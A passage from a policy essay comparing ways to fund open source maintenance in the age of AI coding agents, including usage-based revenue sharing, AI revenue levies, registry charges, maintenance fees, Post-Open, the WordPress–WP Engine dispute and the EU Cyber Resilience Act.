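Voluntary support has worked for some projects. Companies pay engineers to work on Linux, and Google pays for JAX, so a levy for either would mostly replace existing funding. The case for compulsory funding is strongest for registries and for small libraries that many companies use but none needs badly. Even for these, a government can pay from general taxes, as Germany does. A special charge therefore needs some advantage over general taxation, such as collecting more from the companies that gain most.

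### Sharing revenue by measured use

Under the "Spotify model" of Koren and colleagues, AI developers would put part of their subscription revenue into a pool, which would be divided among maintainers according to audited counts of the packages the developers' agents load. The economists don't fix the percentage. They think most of the necessary infrastructure exists, because AI companies already meter tokens and tool calls for billing, but that the companies still need to coordinate. If only one developer shared its revenue, it would have higher costs than its rivals, which is the assurance problem again.

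The scheme's great merit is that it covers little-known packages. When an agent installs PyTorch, the count automatically includes mpmath. But download counts can be badly misleading. Suppose a $100,000 pool is to be divided between a calendar package and a matrix package, each of which is worth $1 million a year to its users and costs $50,000 a year to maintain. The calendar package records 9 million downloads and the matrix package 1 million. Six million of the calendar downloads come from bots set up to raise the payout. Many of the rest come from automated tests that download the package again on every run, while users of the matrix package tend to keep a local copy. The calendar package has 30,000 distinct customers and the matrix package has 20,000.

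| How the pool is divided | Calendar package | Matrix package |
|---|---|---|
| By all downloads | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| By downloads, after removing the bots | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| By customers, each counted once | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| By customers, with payments capped at the cost of upkeep | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Because of the bots, $15,000 went to one project instead of the other, and the split is still lopsided without them. Counting customers helps, but it doesn't measure how much each customer gains. The cap does the most to match payments to the work, but someone then has to check what upkeep costs.

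The scheme could also make cheating unprofitable by dividing each customer's money separately. If a customer pays $20 a month and the AI developer shares 5% of it, that dollar would go only to the packages this customer's agent used. Someone whose agent installed their own package millions of times could still send it at most $1 a month, and would need another $20 account to send it more.

If the developer paid a cent per installation, it would save money by training its agents to write their own calendar code instead of installing a package, and users would end up with more untested software. A fixed share of revenue removes that incentive because the total stays the same whatever the agents install. The developer would still choose the packages and count the installations, so the auditor would have to be independent of it.

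Revenue sharing would have to be generous to replace what projects lose. By the economists' figures, even if grants covered half of a project's income, people who use it through agents would have to bring in 68% of what direct users do. Whitacre adds that musicians don't love Spotify, which suggests that most maintainers might be unhappy with a small share of a large pool.

### A line on the cloud bill

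Whitacre's own idea was to add an open source charge to the big cloud providers' invoices, in proportion to what each customer spends on computing. It did not include a way to divide the money, so that would require a foundation or a formula like the one above. At a rate of 0.1%, a firm with a monthly bill of $10,000 would pay $10, and every $100 billion of cloud spending would raise $100 million.

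Under a charge on rented machines, a bank and an AI developer that rent the same number would pay the same. Unlike a charge on AI companies, it would not single out AI for something banks also do. It would miss companies that own their data centres, including Google, unless they paid the same rate on their own use.

Whitacre talked to a couple of candidate companies and concluded that the charge would be hard to coordinate. The first cloud provider to add it to its bills would look slightly more expensive than the others. He describes it as the voluntary approach that would feel most like a tax, and quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that companies will ever give an amount people accept as enough "unless it is forced, taxed". If a law required the charge, it would be a tax on cloud computing with its revenue set aside for a specific purpose.

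### A levy on AI revenue

Copyright law offers a model for a levy on AI. People copy music and films at home, where nobody can sell them a licence or check what they copy. West Germany responded in 1965 with a charge on recording equipment, and many European countries now have one on phones, discs or other storage. Manufacturers and importers pay it, usually as a sum per device, and pass it on in the price. Collecting societies, which manage rights for many authors, divide the money using sales figures, broadcasts and surveys.

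Training resembles home copying in that nobody can trace most of a model's output to particular works. In 2023 the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on the providers of generative AI, with the money going to collecting societies. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawful access to, with no right for authors to refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue, at a rate set by officials, to a central body that would distribute it to authors. In January 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee said it wanted authors to be paid but rejected a general licence to train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI revenue could go to the government for redistribution. On Anthropic's revenue for the year to September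 2026, that would be about $1 billion.

None of these plans addresses software maintenance. Programmers might qualify for the copyright schemes, because copyright law treats code as a kind of literary work. Using an open source licence might not disqualify them, since the EU's highest court held in 2013 that authors who had permitted copying could still be owed compensation for private copies.

But a copyright levy would pay the wrong people for this purpose. It compensates whoever wrote the text, so it would send money to people who wrote code for abandoned projects and little to someone who mainly reviews other people's changes. The payments would also be small. If a levy raised $680 million a year, which is 1% of the revenue in the earlier example, and ten million people had code in the training data, each would get $68. Splitting the money by lines of code would favor programmers who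 write verbose code.

A levy could instead pay into a fund for upkeep. The tax authority would collect, say, 1% of AI revenue above a threshold, and an agency like Germany's would choose the projects. That would direct the money to projects that need work, but copying would no longer justify the levy, and AI developers could reasonably ask why a bank that runs the same software pays nothing. In 2010 the same European court took a similar objection seriously, ruling that Spain could not apply its copying levy indiscriminately to equipment that businesses bought for other purposes. A levy on all large software users would be fairer, but it is further from anything a parliament has proposed.

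### What registries charge

Registries have got much further than legislators. According to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), the public registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads this year, at a cost of millions of dollars. The registries call it "tempting" to charge for each download. A charge of one cent each would raise $100 billion, but raising $10 million would take only one dollar per million downloads, which is probably less than it would cost to bill most users.

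So registries have focused on the largest commercial users. In their first joint letter, Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), they asked for a new arrangement. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* reports that Brian Fox of Sonatype later said payment "has to become mandatory, not optional". He said some organisations were downloading each of the same 10,000 components a million times a month.

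Open VSX, a registry of add-ons for programming tools, introduced paid plans in April 2026. *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) lists AWS, Google and the coding tool Cursor as the first customers. Companies pay according to how many requests per second they make over time, and they get guaranteed service. Individual programmers and open source projects pay nothing. AI developers already pay usage fees here for a service they need.

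Sonatype's Maven Central registry briefly blocks very heavy downloaders and shows them an error message. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* warns that blocks can grow to 30 days if the heavy downloading continues. Since 1 October 2026, the registry has also required a paid plan from anyone who publishes packages of a "commercial nature". Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026) defines these as packages that support a company's commercial product or service, however few the company publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish Java libraries that customers use to call their paid models, and these seem to fit the definition.

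Charges like these don't conflict with the open source definition. An open source licence lets anyone copy the code, but it doesn't oblige anyone to deliver it free of charge a million times a month.

It is hard to tell who is a heavy commercial user. The free tier for other publishers covers roughly the lowest 90% by volume. Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* puts the 90th percentile at 1,167 files, 78 megabytes and seven releases a month. Kotlin programmers often publish one library for many kinds of device, which multiplies the files. In an online discussion with Fox, one of them said that the limits would not allow even one full release, although the project makes only two a year. Going over the limit in one month starts a 30-day grace period, and projects in this position can ask for a higher limit, though a volunteer has to write the request.

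In July Sonatype accepted that file counts and release sizes were a poor basis for prices, because they often reflect how a project builds its software rather than what it earns. *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026) says the company is working on separate prices and is worried that the wrong prices would split the registry into thousands of private registries. This has begun to happen in a small way. Codename One, which makes tools for building phone apps, is moving its releases to its own storage because it didn't want to pass the bill on to its users. It says Sonatype has every right to charge.

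Downloads by AI agents complicate usage fees. If an agent runs on the AI developer's servers, its downloads look like part of one enormous customer's traffic, but if it runs on the user's laptop, they look like an ordinary programmer's. Sonatype acknowledges that a platform may look like a single heavy user even when each of its customers behaves reasonably. The company that runs the platform is in the best position to keep a shared local copy of the packages, so it makes sense to bill that company.

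Sonatype decides what counts as a reasonable level of free publishing "at its discretion". It also sells a program that keeps local copies of packages, the kind of tool it recommends to companies that exceed the download limits. This is a good reason for someone else to review the limits, though it doesn't make them wrong.

In September 2026 the board of OpenSSF, whose members use package registries, backed paid service models for them. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that downloads are growing by 30 to 50% a year while funding stays flat, and that the board's members "intend to participate" as paying customers. This is closer to a statement of intent than to the pledge of money described in Woollacott's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (2026). Still, a joint statement can help without a law when each company is willing to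 pay only if it expects the others to. The money would keep the registries running, but none of it would go to the maintainers of the packages.

### Maintenance fees and Post-Open

A project can also charge its users directly. Rob Mensching, who leads WiX, a tool for building Windows installers, created the Open Source Maintenance Fee. The source code keeps its open source licence, and anyone may still build the program from it. The ready-made version that most people install comes with a separate contract. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Open Source Maintenance Fee Agreement* requires payment only from users who earn revenue with the software.

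Polly, a library that helps programs cope with failed connections, has adopted the scheme. *Introducing the Open Source Maintenance Fee for Polly* (Hulen, 2026) sets the fee at $20 a month for any company that earns at least $20,000 from a product that uses the library, however many of its products use it. Hulen's team started asking for payment on 16 November 2026. It had received grants from funds run by Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub, but it couldn't plan its work around money that might not come again.

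WiX shows that companies do pay. It had almost 100 paying companies after six months, when Mensching (2026) learned that many people had upgraded without noticing the new contract. By June 2026 it had 304, according to *WiX Toolset surpasses 300 sponsors* (Mensching, 2026). At Polly's price, 304 payers would bring in about $73,000 a year, or about half of a $150,000 salary. That is a good result for one project, but WiX is a tool companies choose deliberately. A firm that installed PyTorch would not want to sign separate contracts for SymPy, mpmath and every other package installed with it.

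Small firms objected first, with some independent developers fearing that the fee would bankrupt them, and Mensching responded by exempting anyone with less than $10,000 in yearly revenue. Another objection is that the scheme obeys the open source definition only on paper. Stannard argues in *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem* that the difference between this scheme and an outright change of licence is legal and has no practical meaning for users, because commercial users pay either way. This is slightly overstated, because anyone who dislikes the fee can build the program from source, and someone else may publish a free version, which a restrictive licence would forbid.

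Coding agents will make it easier to avoid the fee, since they can build a package from source in minutes. But if an agent installs Polly's ready-made version for a dentist who sells her booking system to other dentists, she may owe $20 a month without having seen the contract. It seems fair to expect the developer to have the agent show her the fee before installing anything. The fee doesn't apply to training, because models learn from the source code.

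Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, wants a bigger change. His Post-Open plan would put many programs into one collection under a single contract. Individuals and small businesses would use it for nothing. Under the draft in Post Open's *Post-Open Paid Contract* (2024), the rules for everyone else would work like this:

- A company with revenue above $5 million a year pays 1% of all its revenue if it sells access to the software as a service, builds it into devices or modifies it.
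- An outside accounting firm collects the money, along with a report of which programs the company used and how much.
- The organisation running Post-Open sees only the totals and divides the money among the programs' contributors.

A company has no reason to understate its use, because its payment doesn't depend on what it reports. But the formula for dividing the money is unfinished, and Post Open may hold back up to half of its gross revenue as a reserve.

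At the 1% rate, a firm with revenue of $5.1 million pays $51,000 a year, perhaps for a single program, while one with $4.9 million pays nothing. Anthropic would owe about $350 million for the year to September. A company will sign only if the collection is worth that much to it, which it can't be until many good projects have joined, and projects have little reason to join before companies pay. Perens told EditorDavid, in *Slashdot's Interview with Bruce Perens*, that rich companies need security and proof of where their software came from more than they need it to be free. That may be true, but Linux distributors already sell both.

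Post-Open is not open source, because it charges some users for things that every open source licence allows. Perens accepts this, as the name suggests. DevClass' *Preserving the magic of free* (2024) reports the opposing view of the founder of Percona, a database company, that new kinds of licence won't fix open source's business problems. Readers of Slashdot's *Is It Time For Open Source to Start Charging For Access?* objected that programmers adopt free software without asking anyone, but a bill brings in the purchasing department, which may prefer a large vendor. Others pointed to projects that started charging and lost users to a free fork. Existing versions of a program stay free, so a project that joined Post-Open would compete with its own earlier versions.

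### WordPress and WP Engine

Private parties can go further than charging a fee to compel contributions. WordPress, which is open source, runs more than 40% of the world's websites. Its co-founder, Matt Mullenweg, controls WordPress.org, the site from which WordPress installations fetch updates and plugins. He also heads Automattic, a company that sells WordPress hosting. Mullenweg complained that WP Engine, a rival hosting company, earned a fortune from WordPress while contributing about 40 hours of work a week, compared with nearly 4,000 from Automattic.

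On 20 September 2024 Automattic sent WP Engine a proposed contract for 8% of its monthly revenue, payable in cash, in staff time spent working on WordPress, or in a mix of the two. Automattic formally based the demand on WP Engine's use of trademarks, because the WordPress licence lets anyone run a hosting business without paying. WP Engine refused. Within days Mullenweg cut it off from WordPress.org, so its customers could no longer update their plugins in the usual way, and in October he took over the WordPress.org page of one of its popular plugins. WP Engine sued, and in December a federal judge in California ordered WordPress.org to restore its access while the case continued.

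The complaint behind the demand may well have been fair. WP Engine looks a lot like one of Buytaert's "Takers", and the option of paying in staff time was sensible. But before the demand arrived, no rule required hosting companies to pay 8%, or anything else. Mullenweg's side set the rate and stood to receive the money, and he controlled the punishment, which fell mainly on website owners who had done nothing wrong. A judge or a parliament would have to separate those roles.

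Mullenweg would have done better to have WordPress.org publish a price for all large hosting companies, including Automattic, based on the traffic they sent to it. That would have been a registry charge like the one at Open VSX. It would have raised far less than 8% of WP Engine's revenue, because serving updates costs much less than that.

### Duties to fix and report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies rather than a levy. It covers companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. They must check the components they build in, including open source ones, and keep a list of at least the main ones. They must also report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainers and share the code for any fix they write.

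These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose have none of these duties, and foundations that support open source have lighter ones and can't be fined.

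Anthropic's Claude Code is a program that customers install, so the Act should cover it and the packages inside it. If Anthropic's engineers fixed a fault in one of those packages, they would have to share the fix with its maintainers. The servers that answer Claude Code's requests are probably covered too, since the program can't work without them. The computers that train the model almost certainly aren't, and neither is a package that the agent adds to a customer's own project. If the customer then sells the result in the EU, the customer takes on the duties. A customer who only uses it on their own website, such as a dentist with a booking page, probably has none.

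The harm argument fits this law better than it fits any levy, because the law requires companies whose products could hurt people to take steps that prevent the injury. The law also helps with repairing faults, which is the bottleneck. But the duty to report could make matters worse for a project like curl. If a thousand manufacturers find the same fault in the same month, its maintainers could receive a thousand reports. A shared team such as Akrites could combine them, but the Act doesn't require anyone to pay the maintainers for reading them. It does allow voluntary security certificates for open source projects, which manufacturers could pay for.

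### Prices, borders and control

AI developers would pass much of any levy on to customers. A 1% charge would add about 20 cents to a $20 subscription if passed on in full. This is a weak objection to a levy, since the increase is small and customers also benefit from the software. The burden on those who pay is a stronger argument against fixed fees, which take a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large one's.

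A more serious limit on levies is that the upkeep one country funds benefits the whole world. A government can tax what a company sells in its territory, as France does with its 3% tax on some digital services, but each country has the same reason as each of the ten firms to let others pay. US administrations have also threatened tariffs over the French tax, and most of the companies that an AI levy would hit are American. The EU is the most likely place to start because it is large enough to gain a good deal from its own spending. A charge by a registry avoids the problem of borders because the registry can apply the same price everywhere.

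Whoever distributes a levy's proceeds could influence projects just as a large sponsor can, though governments can affect projects even without funding them. In 2024, for example, Linux removed several maintainers with links to Russia, citing sanctions. To limit this risk, the proceeds should go to several independent funds with published rules, so that a maintainer who falls out with one can apply to another. A levy should also give companies credit for useful staff time, or it will penalize those that already contribute.

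The table rates the voluntary and compulsory instruments on the same four points. Targeting is how well the money or work reaches software that needs it, and independence is how free the recipients are from whoever pays or decides. The ratings are judgements, and better-designed instruments could improve several of them.

| Instrument | Money raised | Targeting | Independence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
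| Company gifts to foundations | Medium: $12.5 million in the largest joint grant | Medium: mostly security | Medium: foundations choose, but donors can leave | High: already common |
| Product credits | Little or no cash | Low: suits the donor's products | Low | High: already common |
| Open Source Pledge | Low: $4.6 million in a year | Good where members trace their dependencies | Good: many separate payers | High for a member, but few join |
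| Open Source Endowment | Very low so far | Good: ranks projects by risk | High | Slow: needs far more capital |
| Tax-financed fund, as in Germany | Medium: €27.4 million in the 2027 draft | Good | Medium: depends on the government | High in countries that want one |
| Revenue sharing by use | Medium to high, depending on the rate | Good for hidden dependencies, poor if based on raw counts | Low unless outsiders audit it | Medium: easy to build, hard to agree |
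| Line on cloud bills | High: $100 million per $100 billion at 0.1% | Depends on who divides it | Good: very many payers | Low without a law |
| Levy on AI revenue | Very high: $680 million from one company at 1% | Poor if paid to authors, good if paid to an upkeep fund | Medium: depends on the government | Low: tariffs and lobbying |
| Registry charges | Medium: enough to run registries if large users pay | Exact, but nothing for maintainers | Medium: the operator sets the terms | High: under way |
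| Maintenance fee | Low per project: $240 a year from each company at Polly's rate | Exact for projects that charge | High | Medium: suits well-known tools |
| Post-Open | High in theory | Unknown: no finished formula | Medium | Very low |
| Demand by a project's leader, as at WordPress | High if the target gives in | Poor: cash goes to a competitor | Very low | Very low: leads to court |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None, but it produces reports and fixes | Good for components of products sold in the EU | High: maintainers can reject a fix | High: already law |
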